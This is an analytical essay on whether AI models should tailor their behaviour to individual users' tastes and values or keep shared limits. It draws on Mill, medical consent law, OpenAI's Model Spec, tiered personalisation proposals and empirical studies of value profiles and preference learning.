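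Still, an assistant sometimes has to trade one primary good against another. If a hotel room costs £180 with a refund option and £140 without, a user has to choose between keeping her options open and saving £40. The assistant can't tell which is better for her without some idea of how likely she is to cancel and how much £40 means to her. Amartya Sen made a related criticism in his 1979 lecture *Equality of What?*. He argued that people differ in what they can do with the same goods, and that someone with a disability may need more money than others to live as well. A user in a wheelchair, for example, can't save money by taking a cheap room up two flights of stairs.

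### What almost everyone would welcome

The argument so far assumes that there are things nearly everyone wants. The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller doubts this in *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (2022), an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong. He asks whom a household robot should obey when it serves two parents, an impulsive teenager, a toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's disease. It can't please all of them all the time, and Miller thinks aligning AI with "humans in general" fails for the same reason on a larger scale.

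On LessWrong, a commenter whom Miller addresses as Charlie disagreed. Charlie thought it perfectly fine, for the near future, to align an AI system with whoever buys it. For systems powerful enough to reshape the world, Charlie argued that much could be better "in ways that would please almost everyone". Charlie's example was that someone dying of cancer should plainly be saved. Charlie added that some people's wish to dominate others may be impossible to satisfy all the time, so designers should set it aside and build AI that does the good things that are possible.

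Miller agreed in principle but not in practice. He replied that almost every value is becoming partisan, and cited research into extending human life as an example. Governments won't put serious money into it, and he thinks billions of people consider death natural and good and might regard an AI that postponed it as evil. But Charlie had asked about curing a patient, which is far less controversial than abolishing old age. Elsewhere in the discussion, Miller says that people in most cultures agree that murder is worse than assault, assault worse than theft, and theft worse than voluntary trade. So people still seem to share many values, despite his objection.

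It is less clear how this helps a single user, a case Miller had set aside as relatively simple. Nearly everyone agrees that a cancer patient should have the chance to be cured. But a particular patient may be deciding whether to have a third round of chemotherapy for a small chance of another year, or to spend the spring at home. Like most people, she values both survival and time with her family, and the assistant can't infer her decision from that consensus.

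### Paternalism and the duty to ask

An assistant that relies on what is good for people in general may override the person it is talking to. John Stuart Mill gave the classic form of this objection in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that the most ordinary person knows far more about her own feelings and circumstances than anyone else can. Outsiders have to rely on general presumptions, which may be wrong, and they may well misapply even the correct ones.

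Mill thought general knowledge was sometimes enough to act on. If an official sees a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge and has no time to warn him, the official may pull him back, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is merely risky, Mill thought the official should warn him and let him cross, since only the man can judge whether he has a good enough reason to take the risk.

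Defenders of role standards can reply that respect for autonomy is one of the standards. The assistant that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe stays neutral on hard choices, and Askell and Carlsmith say they don't want Claude to lecture, give needless warnings or condescend. This answers the charge that role standards are paternalistic by design, but the assistant can't tell from it whether a particular remark is paternalistic. For example, a reminder about the odds is a kindness to a gambler who has asked for help to stop, but a nuisance to someone who bets five pounds on one horse race a year.

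The comparison with a good doctor raises a different difficulty, because a good doctor is supposed to find out what the patient cares about. *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) concerned Nadine Montgomery, a diabetic woman of small build whose obstetrician hadn't told her that diabetic mothers have a 9–10% risk that the baby's shoulders will get stuck during birth. The obstetrician thought the risk of serious harm to the baby was very small, and that women told about the problem would ask for a caesarean, which she believed wasn't in their interest. Montgomery's son was born with severe disabilities. The UK Supreme Court held that a doctor must disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably think it significant, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would.

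A doctor can meet the "reasonable person" part of this test by knowing what people in general care about, but the rest requires attention to the particular patient. An assistant modeled on a good doctor should therefore learn about its individual user. It doesn't need a stored profile and can start out knowing nothing about the user, as long as it notices what she says and asks about what matters. This fits Christiano's view that an aligned assistant tries to learn what its user wants. The role-standards argument supports only an assistant that does this learning.

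A doctor can't always ask what a patient wants. In 1979 an Ontario doctor, David Shulman, treated Georgette Malette, who was unconscious and losing blood after a car crash. A nurse had found a card in Malette's purse stating that she was a Jehovah's Witness and refused blood under any circumstances. Shulman gave her a transfusion anyway, and may well have saved her life. She sued, and the courts awarded her $20,000 for battery. Without the card, the transfusion would have been good medical practice, because almost anyone in her position would want one, and a doctor who knows nothing else about a patient should act on that.

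## The case for individual tastes within shared limits

Malette's card limited what doctors could do to her own body, but it would not have bound them in treating her child. In 1995 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld a court order under which doctors had given a baby a transfusion against the wishes of her parents, who were Jehovah's Witnesses. Supporters of *bounded personalisation* would similarly have an assistant follow the user's wishes on some matters and keep to limits she cannot change on the rest.

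### Limits set by states, companies and users

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) developed this idea for language models in *Personalisation within bounds*, before ChatGPT had a memory feature. They call a model personalised if it adapts to one user's values, to her narrower preferences about length or formality, for example, or to facts it has learned about her. They expected companies to build such models soon, and wanted to settle beforehand who would control which part of a model's behaviour.

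Kirk and colleagues propose three tiers. At Tier One, the company that supplies the model must block responses that are very likely to be illegal, such as terrorist content or threats of violence. At Tier Two, that company, or another one that builds an app on the model, adds rules that reflect its own values. It might forbid abusive messages, or require the model to give several viewpoints when someone asks whether cannabis should be legal. At Tier Three, the user chooses among whatever the first two tiers allow. No tier can override the one above it. Under this proposal, the model would mostly refuse requests that break a Tier One rule, but might respond to those that break a Tier Two rule with only a warning or an offer of support.

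Inventing a birthday to get a table is unlikely to be a crime, so Tier One would probably allow it and leave the decision to companies. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should not lie, but another company could let its users decide. If a user wants the lie and the assistant refuses, then on Christiano's definition the assistant is not trying to do what she wants, unless she would disown the lie on reflection. Supporters of bounded personalisation accept this drawback.

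The limits are also not fully shared. Holocaust denial is a crime in Germany but not in the United States, so Tier One differs between them. Tier Two can differ between two apps that run on the same model. And anyone with enough skill and hardware can run an openly released model without limits. Kirk and colleagues admit this, and say they assume that companies will act in good faith or that regulators will make them. In the paper's 2024 journal version, they present what the limits should be, and who should decide them, as an open question.

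### What may vary from user to user

The tiers define who sets each limit but provide little guidance on what the limits should cover. Gârbacea partly fills this gap by sorting an assistant's behaviour into three categories.

| Treatment | Examples | Gârbacea's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Adapt to the user | Style, tone, length, format, level of expertise | The effects fall mainly on the user |
| Adapt with safeguards | Value-laden or sensitive topics, emotionally charged conversations, vulnerable users | Adapting could reinforce harmful patterns |
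| Keep the same for everyone | Factual accuracy, safety-critical information, misinformation, content that harms third parties | The effects reach other people |

Her main safeguards are that users should be able to see what the assistant has inferred about them, correct or delete it, and manually set preferences that override the inferred ones.

The table's test is whether a behaviour affects other people or mainly the user. Mill used a similar test in *On Liberty*, where he argued that society may restrain a person against his will only to prevent harm to others. Gârbacea counts factual accuracy among the behaviours that affect others, and a false claim about vaccines does affect them when a user repeats it to her neighbours. It is harder to see who else is harmed if the assistant calls a retired man's unpublished novel a masterpiece at his request. The assistant should probably still be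 honest with him, because honesty is a shared value or because flattery is bad for him, but neither reason comes from the test.

### Four requests

Answer length is the easiest preference to accommodate. Nobody else has to read the answers, so a user who likes short ones should get them, as long as they don't leave out essential information. A two-line answer about paracetamol, for example, still needs to include the maximum dose.

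A vegetarian's own dinner is nearly as easy. Whatever her reason for avoiding meat, the meal mainly affects her, so the assistant should find her something without it. The test is less helpful if she is ordering for four and wants no meat on the table, because her friends have to eat the dinner too. And if she objects to killing animals, she will say that a steak harms a third party. If animals count as third parties, the assistant should refuse to help anyone cook a steak. If they don't, the company has taken a side against her in a moral dispute. Anyone applying the test must first decide who counts as "others", and the test provides no way to do that.

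Suppose another user wants only political news that agrees with her. Her reading habits barely affect anyone else, so the request looks like a matter of taste. But if millions of people make the same request, they may have too little information in common to argue about politics productively. Gârbacea fears this, and Kirk and colleagues list polarisation among the societal risks of personalised models. Similarly, one car's exhaust does no noticeable harm, but governments still regulate exhaust. The answer therefore depends on whether the test applies to a single request or to a policy of granting all such requests, and Gârbacea doesn't specify which.

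Gârbacea's rule about accuracy would keep out false stories, but an assistant could still select true ones that all favour the same party. She would let the assistant satisfy the user's preferences only while it also shows the user a range of viewpoints. She adds that many people would rather not live in a filter bubble, so an assistant that learned this about a user would serve that user's wishes by showing varied views. That is a good answer for those people, but not for someone who has thought about it and still wants agreeable news. Treating everyone the same also has a drawback. Gârbacea cites research by Abdulhai and colleagues in which heavy use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on a contested question.

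The last user wants no safety warnings. If the risk falls only on that user, Gârbacea's test implies that the assistant should stop giving them. Yet her table keeps safety-critical information the same for everyone, and her explanation of it extends the rule to content that could harm "users or third parties". This departs from her test but seems more sensible. Suppose the user takes the blood thinner warfarin and has switched off warnings because she is tired of being told to consult a doctor. Weeks later she asks how much ibuprofen to take for a headache. Taking the two drugs together can cause serious bleeding. Her decision to skip the boilerplate could hardly cover a danger she had never heard of.

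A climber who has read today's avalanche forecast and tells the assistant to stop repeating it is in a different position, because he knows what he is turning down. He is like the man in Mill's example who may cross an unsafe bridge once someone has warned him. A workable rule might let users decline warnings they already understand. To apply this rule to drug warnings, the assistant would have to know which drugs a user takes and what she has already heard about them. So even a limit that is the same for everyone can require knowledge of the individual user.

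### Fixed rules and defaults in OpenAI's Model Spec

The *Model Spec* is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave, and the current version dates from 29 October 2026. It gives every instruction a level of authority. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list the levels in descending order as root, system, developer, user and guideline. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found this order essentially unchanged from the previous version. Root-level rules come only from the Spec. User-level rules hold until the user explicitly overrides them, while context alone can be enough to override guidelines.

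OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, published in March 2026, gives an example of a fixed rule and an adjustable one. If a user asks for help making a bomb, the model should keep to a safety boundary whatever she says. If she asks the model to roast her, it should generally do so, despite a default rule against abusing people. The October revision made at least one fixed rule adjustable by moving it from root level to user level. Under that rule, a model acting on a user's behalf should disclose irreversible actions and prefer reversible ones. A user can now override it, for example by telling the model to delete a folder without keeping a copy.

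KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that OpenAI also dropped most of its detailed style rules and wants style to depend more on what users like. This fits the top row of Gârbacea's table. Mowshowitz objects that the cuts included passages telling the model to love humanity and be curious. "Loving humanity is not a 'style' to then retire," he writes. He and OpenAI evidently disagree about where style ends and values begin, and the whole table depends on that distinction.

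OpenAI's fixed rules also cover harm to the user. In an earlier account of the Spec, OpenAI listed preventing "serious harm to our users or others" among its aims. In October 2025 it added a root-level section that discourages language likely to make a user isolated or emotionally reliant on the assistant. A lonely user who wants to hear that she needs nobody else mainly risks harming herself, but she can't opt out of that section.

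Some of OpenAI's limits also depend on who the user is. Since December 2025 the Spec has included extra principles for users aged 13 to 17, under which the assistant should refuse, among other things, to join them in violent or sexualised role-play. An assistant has to know or guess a user's age to apply these principles. The current version leaves adults more room to make their own mistakes. Mowshowitz quotes a passage about a user who may come to regret sending an angry email, in which the model can help her think about that but shouldn't treat its prediction of her eventual decision as one she has already made.

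The Spec describes what OpenAI is aiming for. KIberblick quotes the company's admission that the models people use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

### Morality, convention and personal business

Developmental psychologists have found that people sort rules in a somewhat similar way from an early age. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* describes a test that Elliot Turiel devised in the 1970s to find out whether a child regards a rule as moral or as a convention. A researcher tells the child about a pupil who pushes another off a swing, and asks whether that was wrong. If the child says yes, the researcher asks whether it would still be wrong at a school in another country, and whether it would be wrong if the head teacher said there was no rule against it. A child who says yes to both is treating the rule as moral, while one who thinks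 the act would be fine elsewhere, or with the head teacher's permission, is treating it as a convention. The researcher also asks the child to explain why the act was wrong.

In many studies over the following decade, children answered much as Turiel expected. They said that hitting, stealing and breaking other people's things would be wrong anywhere, whatever the authorities said, usually because someone got hurt. They thought chewing gum in class or calling a teacher by her first name was wrong only where a rule forbade it. Most children drew the distinction by age four.

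Turiel's colleague Larry Nucci studied a third group of matters, such as choice of friends or hairstyle. Children and teenagers tended to think these were the person's own business and that nobody should make rules about them. Turiel and Banas (2020), in *The Development of Moral and Social Judgments*, treat the moral, the conventional and the personal as separate systems of thought that children develop. Lumen Learning's textbook *Moral Development* reports that about forty years of research support this division.

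Gârbacea's test has no separate category for conventions. A law firm might want its assistant to open letters with "Dear Ms Okafor". The greeting affects other people, but the firm could drop the rule without wronging anyone, so it is a good candidate for Tier Two, where companies set their own rules. The birthday lie fits there less well, because most people would probably still think it wrong to deceive the restaurant even if the company behind the app allowed it.

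These studies are less helpful in harder cases, because the early ones used examples that the researchers considered clear. People also disagree about which matters are personal. Judith Smetana's research on families found that teenagers tend to regard their clothes and bedrooms as their own business, while parents often see them as matters of convention or safety. Richard Shweder and Jonathan Haidt argued that Turiel's definition of morality "does not travel well", because people in non-Western cultures treat many more things as moral. In a 1987 study by Shweder and colleagues, Hindu adults in Bhubaneswar, India, judged it a serious wrong for a widow to eat fish. Turiel and his colleagues replied that people who believe the meal harms her dead husband's spirit are still thinking about harm but have different beliefs about the facts. Whoever is right, a widow who asks an assistant for a fish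 recipe may consider the meal a matter of taste even if her neighbours think it is a sin.

Even if everyone drew the line in the same place, they could all be wrong. Turiel's test is meant to identify which judgements are moral, and moral judgements can be mistaken.

### Who decides where the limits go

Kirk and colleagues concede the main objection to bounded personalisation, that choosing the limits means making contentious value judgements. They suggest that users might have a rude assistant but not a racist one, and that an assistant might express different political views within the limits of liberal democratic values, which would exclude fascism. Many readers will agree, but people who reject liberal democracy won't, and personalisation is supposed to respect their differences too.

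Kirk and colleagues also leave open which rules belong in which tier, apart from putting illegal content in Tier One. They compare this difficulty to one in Britain's Online Safety Bill, whose early drafts treated "legal but harmful" material separately from illegal material. The government dropped those provisions for adults in late 2022, after critics said they threatened free speech.

Gârbacea opposes pooling people's preferences partly because no way of combining them is neutral, but setting common limits also requires someone to combine people's views or choose among them. She could reply that her proposal requires this for far fewer questions, and that some of them, such as whether an assistant should help someone threaten a neighbour, hardly divide people. An assistant without personalisation has the same problem. Kirk and colleagues note that roughly 20 workers supplied 80% of the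 judgements in one collection used for training, so a handful of people can shape an assistant's behaviour on matters of taste as well.

Her main answer is that fair procedures can make the limits legitimate even if people still disagree about them. Legal systems set rules for people with very different values, and she thinks open deliberation, with a way to contest the results, could do the same for assistants. Assistants still lack much of what legal systems provide. People who dislike a law can vote against the government that passed it or challenge it in court. By contrast, OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries itself, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). It used public input when it revised the Spec in September 2025, but it chose which suggestions to adopt. A user who objects to a limit can complain or switch to another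 company's assistant, which is some protection as long as the companies' limits differ.

Some people would still disagree with the result of a fair procedure. If people voted on whether assistants may help plan steak dinners, a vegetarian who thinks killing animals is wrong would almost certainly lose. She could accept that the vote was fair and still think the result was wrong, as people do with many laws. Her assistant could leave steak out of every dinner it suggested to her.

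## Whether shared values and individual tastes can be separated

Bounded personalisation requires somebody to sort a user's wishes into those the assistant should follow and those that must give way to common limits. This is hard because people differ in some of their values and share some of their tastes. A vegetarian who objects to killing animals holds a value that most people don't share. Nearly everyone dislikes lukewarm soup, but nobody thinks it is wrong to like it. Developers can find out which wishes are common by comparing many users, but they can't find out which wishes are values that way.

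### Nineteen values in different orders

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed an influential theory of basic human values. He thinks these values are likely to be universal because people everywhere have bodily needs, have to coordinate with one another and need their groups to survive. His 1992 theory had ten values, which a 2012 refinement divides into 19, including personal security, tradition, pleasure, achievement, power over other people, tolerance and care for those close to you.

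Schwartz arranges the values in a circle. Neighbouring values have similar motives, so an act that serves one tends to serve the next, while values on opposite sides conflict. Achievement and power sit opposite concern for other people's welfare, and the wish for novelty and independence sits opposite security and tradition. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* explains that the theory's central claim is about this circle; how a particular person ranks the values is a separate matter.

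Schwartz and Cieciuch, in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, tested a questionnaire for the 19 values on 53,472 people, using 32 language versions. It measured 15 of the values reliably in the vast majority of groups and two more in most groups. *Values, intercultural sensitivity, and uncertainty management* reports that researchers have found the circular arrangement of values in many societies, though cultures differ in which values they put first.

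This is good evidence that people in many cultures can describe what they care about in much the same terms, but weaker evidence that they hold the same values. The questionnaire contains 57 short descriptions of people, three for each value, and respondents rate from 1 to 6 how similar each person is to them. If a woman answers "not like me at all" to all three descriptions of power-seekers, the questionnaire has reliably measured a value she doesn't hold. So a value can be on Schwartz's list without being shared in the sense that matters for an assistant's limits.

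The scoring also removes some of what people have in common. Researchers subtract each person's average rating from their individual ratings, so someone who averages 4 and rates security at 5.5 gets the same security score, +1.5, as someone who averages 3 and rates it at 4.5. The resulting profile describes a person's value priorities and leaves out how highly they rate values overall. An assistant could learn from it that someone ranks achievement above tradition, but not whether they would lie to get ahead.

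### Fitting an answer to a user's priorities

Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, tested whether a language model's advice can reflect one person's priorities. They took profiles from a nationally representative US sample of 959 people and picked 152 that differed from each other as much as possible. They had a language model write 1,501 dilemmas, each setting two values from different parts of Schwartz's circle against each other and ending with an open request for advice. They also found such conflicts in 25% of the requests for personal advice in a sample of real chatbot conversations. In the other 75%, presumably, an assistant could give good advice without knowing how the user ranks her values.

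The method first uses a language model to rate the relevance of each of the 19 values to a particular question as 0, 0.5 or 1, and multiplies each rating by the user's own score for that value. It then instructs the answering model to favour the two values with the highest products, and to give less weight to relevant values that the user scores below her average.

A system that follows only a user's top priorities can neglect other things she cares about. Suppose a user asks whether to accept a promotion in a city far from her elderly father. Achievement and care for family might each have a relevance of 1, and security 0.5. If her scores for them are +1.2, +0.3 and +0.8, the products are 1.2, 0.3 and 0.4, so the system selects the two highest, achievement and security. It leaves out care for family, even though she rates it above her own average and half the question is about her father.

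To measure the fit, Poole and Jahanbakhsh had another language model rate how strongly each answer expressed each value. They used rank correlation to compare the order of these ratings with the user's own order, counting only the values relevant to the question. A correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. A third model judged how well each answer's reasoning supported its advice.

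| What the answering model had | Rank correlation with the user's values | Logic score (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 0.13 | 4.00 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.13 | 3.95 |
| The full value profile | 0.29 | 3.64 |
| Only the relevant values | 0.37 | 3.81 |
| The relevant values and added training | 0.52 | 3.41 |

The added training fitted a small set of extra weights for each value, using pairs of answers that did and didn't express it. These results come from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. On the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested only the methods that need no added training and found the same pattern, with correlations of 0.06, 0.07, 0.21 and 0.35.

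Demographic facts made almost no difference. Two women of the same age, ethnicity and party can rank their values quite differently, and neither model could infer those differences from their group. But personal information wasn't enough either, since the full profile did worse than a selection from it. To select from the profile, the system needs a general understanding of which values a question involves, and it applies the same relevance scores to every user. Poole and Jahanbakhsh acknowledge that the same situation may raise different values for different people. For example, some vegetarians see a steak dinner as a moral question, while most of their friends don't.

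Human readers saw a much smaller effect than the one in the table. Fifty-one people rated how strongly answers expressed particular values, on a scale from 1 to 6. The values that the system had targeted averaged 4.44 in ordinary answers and 4.62 in personalised ones, a difference that Poole and Jahanbakhsh report as 0.19. Even in the ordinary answers, the targeted values scored 1.2 points higher than values irrelevant to the question, so the question influenced the values in an answer far more than the user's identity did. These readers rated answers from the method that scored 0.37, so the 0.52 for added training comes only from the language model's ratings.

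Every method had the most trouble with users whose top values were self-enhancing, such as achievement, status and wealth. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that the models' original training made them cautious and considerate, which makes it easier for them to express values centered on other people. If so, an assistant with no information about its user already has its own value priorities, and they suit a user who puts other people first better than one who puts her career first.

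None of this shows that users would prefer the personalised answers, because Poole and Jahanbakhsh measured how well the answers fit a profile, not how satisfied users were. They also warn that advice matched to a person's values may simply persuade that person more easily.

### Who should get the kidney

People may rank their values differently on a questionnaire and still agree about what to do. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) used data from earlier experiments in which participants decided which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in traits such as age, drinking habits and number of dependents.

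Most participants favoured the young over the old and light drinkers over heavy drinkers. When every consideration favoured the same patient, typically more than 90% chose that patient. Participants split when considerations conflicted, for example when one patient had a criminal record and the other had no children to support. In one set of 14 comparisons, some of them easy, 17% of all choices went against the majority. Eight language models went against the majority in 0.2% to 6% of their answers, so a person who consulted one of them would see little sign that people disagree.

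The disagreements partly reflect personal preferences that can be learned from a person's choices, though language models mostly failed to learn them. In one of the experiments, each of 132 people made 40 such choices. Dickerson and colleagues trained simple statistical models on 20 of a person's choices and had them predict the other 20. A decision tree, which works through a short series of yes-or-no questions, got 77% right, and a small neural network got 82%. Language models that saw the same 20 choices in their prompt got between 51% and 64%.

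Much of what made people predictable was nevertheless common to all of them. In another test, Dickerson and colleagues trained the same two kinds of model on everyone's choices together, using only the descriptions of the patients. These pooled models predicted 78% and 77% of the choices. Training on one person's choices instead made the neural network about six percentage points more accurate and did not improve the decision tree. This comparison is rough because the tests used different portions of the data.

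Personal data helped more when participants could also say "flip a coin". The personal models then scored 71% and 76%, against 64% and 67% for the pooled ones. This may be because people differ more in when they would leave the decision to chance than in which patient they favour.

These individual differences are moral judgments rather than tastes. Someone who gives the kidney to a mother of two instead of a younger woman without children thinks it is the right decision, and would probably want a hospital to make it too. If an assistant adapted its advice on kidneys to each doctor's moral views, a patient's chances would depend on which doctor was on duty. Gârbacea's test would rule this out because it affects people other than the user. So an assistant may be able to learn a user's value priorities quite accurately and still have good reason not to act on them.

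### What people mean by the truth

Truthfulness seems a good candidate for a shared value. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed what 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote when asked to imagine instructing an AI model how to behave. The answers come from PRISM, a dataset that also contains the participants' conversations with language models and their ratings of the replies. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, followed by being helpful and friendly, at 23%.

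The share of people who care about truthfulness is probably much higher than the 49% who mentioned it, because the answers averaged only 40 words and people tend to leave out what they take for granted. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale therefore treat the answers as a record of what was foremost in people's minds. Sorting the answers also took judgement, and two human coders agreed only moderately about which values an answer expressed.

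Most of those who asked for truth just used words like "factual" or "accurate", but some explained what they meant. One group wanted the AI to present all sides and let them decide. Another wanted reliable sources or the consensus of experts, and a smaller one appealed to science, peer review or fact-checking. Some wanted knowledge even when it was unpopular, and objected to "political correctness" or "censorship". *PRISM-X* (2026), a related study, separates truthfulness as a moral trait from factual accuracy. An assistant can sincerely give a wrong date, or mislead someone by carefully choosing which correct dates to mention.

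Suppose three users ask whether a herbal supplement cures insomnia. One wants the arguments on both sides, one wants to know what sleep researchers think, and the third suspects the researchers are hiding something. They all want the truth but disagree about where to find it. An assistant could reasonably vary the number of sources it cites or the space it gives to dissenters. But whether the supplement works doesn't depend on who is asking, and if the evidence is clear, an accurate answer may disappoint at least one of them. In one PRISM conversation, a person who asked about the safety of COVID vaccines dismissed factually correct replies as propaganda. Adapting to that user's idea of truth would have meant giving up accuracy, which bounded personalisation is supposed to protect.

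Opinions were more openly divided about whether an AI should seem human. Of the 15% who mentioned this, 57% wanted it, 33% rejected it and the rest had mixed feelings. Some wanted warmth and empathy, and others found the idea creepy. This looks mostly like a difference of taste, so an assistant could chat to one user and be brisk with another. Safety restrictions also divided people. Of the 11% who mentioned them, 65% were in favour and 23% against. An assistant can't give everyone what they ask for on this issue, since some of those restrictions exist to protect other people.

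Users don't always choose what they say they want. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked a random sample of 50 PRISM conversations. They found 12 replies that contained factual claims, and nine of those replies had at least one error. In two cases the user picked the reply with the most mistakes, probably without noticing them. A system that learns only from users' choices would treat the inaccurate reply as the one they prefer.

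### A shared part and a personal part

Reward Basis Decomposition, the method by Eldagla and colleagues that splits users' weights into a shared part and a personal one, works from choices like these. It gives an answer y to a prompt x the following score for user u:

score = e(x, y) · V(w + d_u)

Here e(x, y) is a language model's internal representation of the answer, a list of 4,096 numbers. V defines a few directions (eight in the main set-up) along which answers can be better or worse. The shared weights w describe how much users in general like each direction, and d_u describes how far user u's weights differ from w. Weights can be negative, so the method can represent one user who likes what another dislikes.

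Users' choices alone don't determine how to divide the weights between a shared part and individual deviations, because adding 1 to a shared weight and subtracting 1 from every user's deviation leaves all the scores unchanged. The method chooses a division by penalising large weights, with a penalty of strength a on the shared part and another of strength b on the average squared deviation. For any given set of users' total weights, the total penalty is lowest when the shared part is b / (a + b) times their average. In one tuned set-up, Eldagla and colleagues used 0.01 for a and 10 for b, which makes the shared part 99.9% of the average. "Shared" therefore means average here, and an average has little to do with morality, as an example with three invented users shows.

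| User | Short answers | Bullet points | Honest criticism instead of flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +3 | +2 | +2 |
| Ben | +1 | +2 | +2 |
| Cara | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| **Average** | **+1** | **+2** | **+2** |

All three users like bullet points and honest criticism equally, so the method treats the two the same. The numbers don't show that honesty is a value and bullet points are a taste. The users differ on short answers, but Ben's weight equals the average, so his personal deviation is zero.

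Suppose Dan replaces Ana. Dan hates short answers (−3), likes bullet points (+2) and strongly prefers praise for his poems to honest criticism (−4 for honest criticism). The average for short answers falls from +1 to −1, and the average for honest criticism falls from +2 to 0. An assistant that followed only the shared part would now give long answers and have no preference between honesty and flattery. Ben's preferences haven't changed, but he now has a deviation of +2 for honest criticism, so his liking for it looks like a personal quirk.

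A moral commitment doesn't depend on who uses the assistant. Someone who thinks that assistants shouldn't deceive people has no reason to hold that view less strongly when a new user signs up. Developers may reasonably treat wide agreement as a sign that a value deserves protection. But it is still the developers who turn that value into a limit, and they have to decide whether the limit still holds when the agreement weakens.

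In real data, the shared part was stable within one group of users but carried over less well between datasets. Eldagla and colleagues divided 941 users of a dataset called Community Alignment into two halves and fitted the model to each. The shared part from one half predicted 67.0% of the other half's choices, compared with 67.2% for the shared part fitted to that other half. The shared part from another dataset, PRISM, predicted only 59.8% of the choices in Community Alignment, compared with 70.5% for the one fitted there and 63.6% for an ordinary reward model fitted to neither dataset. The datasets contain different conversations as well as different people, so the change of users may not fully explain the drop. Still, a developer who treated the PRISM result as what people share would have been wrong about many of the users in Community Alignment.

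Eldagla and colleagues also tried to find out what the shared part of Community Alignment consisted of. They compared it with eleven qualities, using example texts that a language model had written to be high or low in each. The shared part matched confidence, helpfulness, fluency and formatting better than chance, but not safety or a quality labelled "values". The matches were weak and depended partly on which model had written the examples, so they are only limited evidence that what these users had in common was largely a liking for a certain kind of writing.

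The personal part made no measurable difference to the predictions, and a looser penalty did not help. For 60 new users, adding a personal part learned from up to 50 of their own choices never improved on the shared part alone. To check that the method could find individual preferences in this kind of data, Eldagla and colleagues added artificial ones to PRISM, and accuracy rose from 54% to 83%.

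This is puzzling, because PRISM participants clearly disagreed when they wrote about whether an AI should seem human. Perhaps the replies they compared rarely differed in that respect, so their choices couldn't reveal the disagreement. If so, an assistant would learn more by asking its users what they want than by watching what they pick. Or perhaps people described an assistant they liked the idea of and then chose replies for other reasons, in which case an assistant would have to find out whether to rely on their descriptions or their choices.

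### Following the value or the wording

Even when a user's choices follow a clear pattern, an assistant may misread it. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who always picks doctors who take time to explain the treatment options, all of whom happen to be family doctors. An assistant that mistakes this coincidence for the patient's preference will keep recommending family doctors instead of looking for a specialist who explains things well.

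Their test recreates this situation. A model first sees between 5 and 40 choices by an invented user, who always picks an option that combines one value with one surface feature over an option that combines another value with the opposite feature. For example, the user might always pick avoiding harm in formal language over justice in informal language. Either the value or the wording alone could explain every choice. The pairings are then swapped, and the model has to predict whether the user will choose avoiding harm in informal language or justice in formal language. Its answer shows whether it has learned the preference for the value or for the wording.

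The nine models in the test followed the value 30% of the time on average, and none did better than 40%. Random guessing would have followed it half the time. Showing the models more of the user's choices made no difference, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. All nine, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are now well behind the best models, and newer ones may do better.

Following the wording may not have been a mistake, since the choices fitted both explanations and someone might care more about tone than about which principle an AI follows. Ashkinaze and colleagues concede that predicting the value isn't always reasonable. But the average rose only to 33% even when they explicitly told the models to go by the user's underlying value.

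Ashkinaze and colleagues also checked their material on people, who predicted the intended choice 91% of the time. These participants already knew which value the user preferred and only had to recognise the option that expressed it, so humans wouldn't necessarily score 91% on the test itself. Language models also did well when given the values. The hard part was working out the value from the choices, and nobody measured how well people do that.

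People could tell values from tastes when somebody explained the difference. Ashkinaze and colleagues draw on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished between what people want and what they want to want. A smoker may want a cigarette but wish she didn't, whereas few people wish they cared less about loyalty. Participants read definitions based on this distinction and then rated items from −2, for a deep value, to +2, for a shallow preference. Excluding midpoint ratings, participants put 70% of the items on the expected side, and 90% once Ashkinaze and colleagues had narrowed the preferences to the 20 most suitable. The values averaged −0.98 and the full set of preferences only 0.34, so people were much surer that justice is a value than that a form of address is a mere preference. Users would probably be similarly unsure if an assistant asked about their wishes.

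### Three reasons for eating no meat

An assistant faces the same problem with a user who has ordered vegetarian food ten times in a row. Her orders are equally consistent with a dislike of meat, an allergy and an objection to killing animals, and another order from an ordinary menu won't show which explanation is right. The three explanations imply different choices only when the assistant has to buy something else for her.

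| Why she avoids meat | A plant burger that tastes like beef | Sweets made with gelatine | A leather bag | Meat grown from cells without slaughter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She dislikes it | Probably not | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| She is allergic to it | Yes, if the ingredients are safe | Risky | Yes | Risky |
| She objects to killing animals | Yes | No | No | Perhaps |

All three rows start from the same ten orders, but no two are the same. A stored preference for "no meat" doesn't show whether a user would want the leather bag. An assistant that extended the preference to everything made from animals would be right about only one of these users, and an assistant that applied it only to food would buy the bag for someone who would be appalled to receive it.

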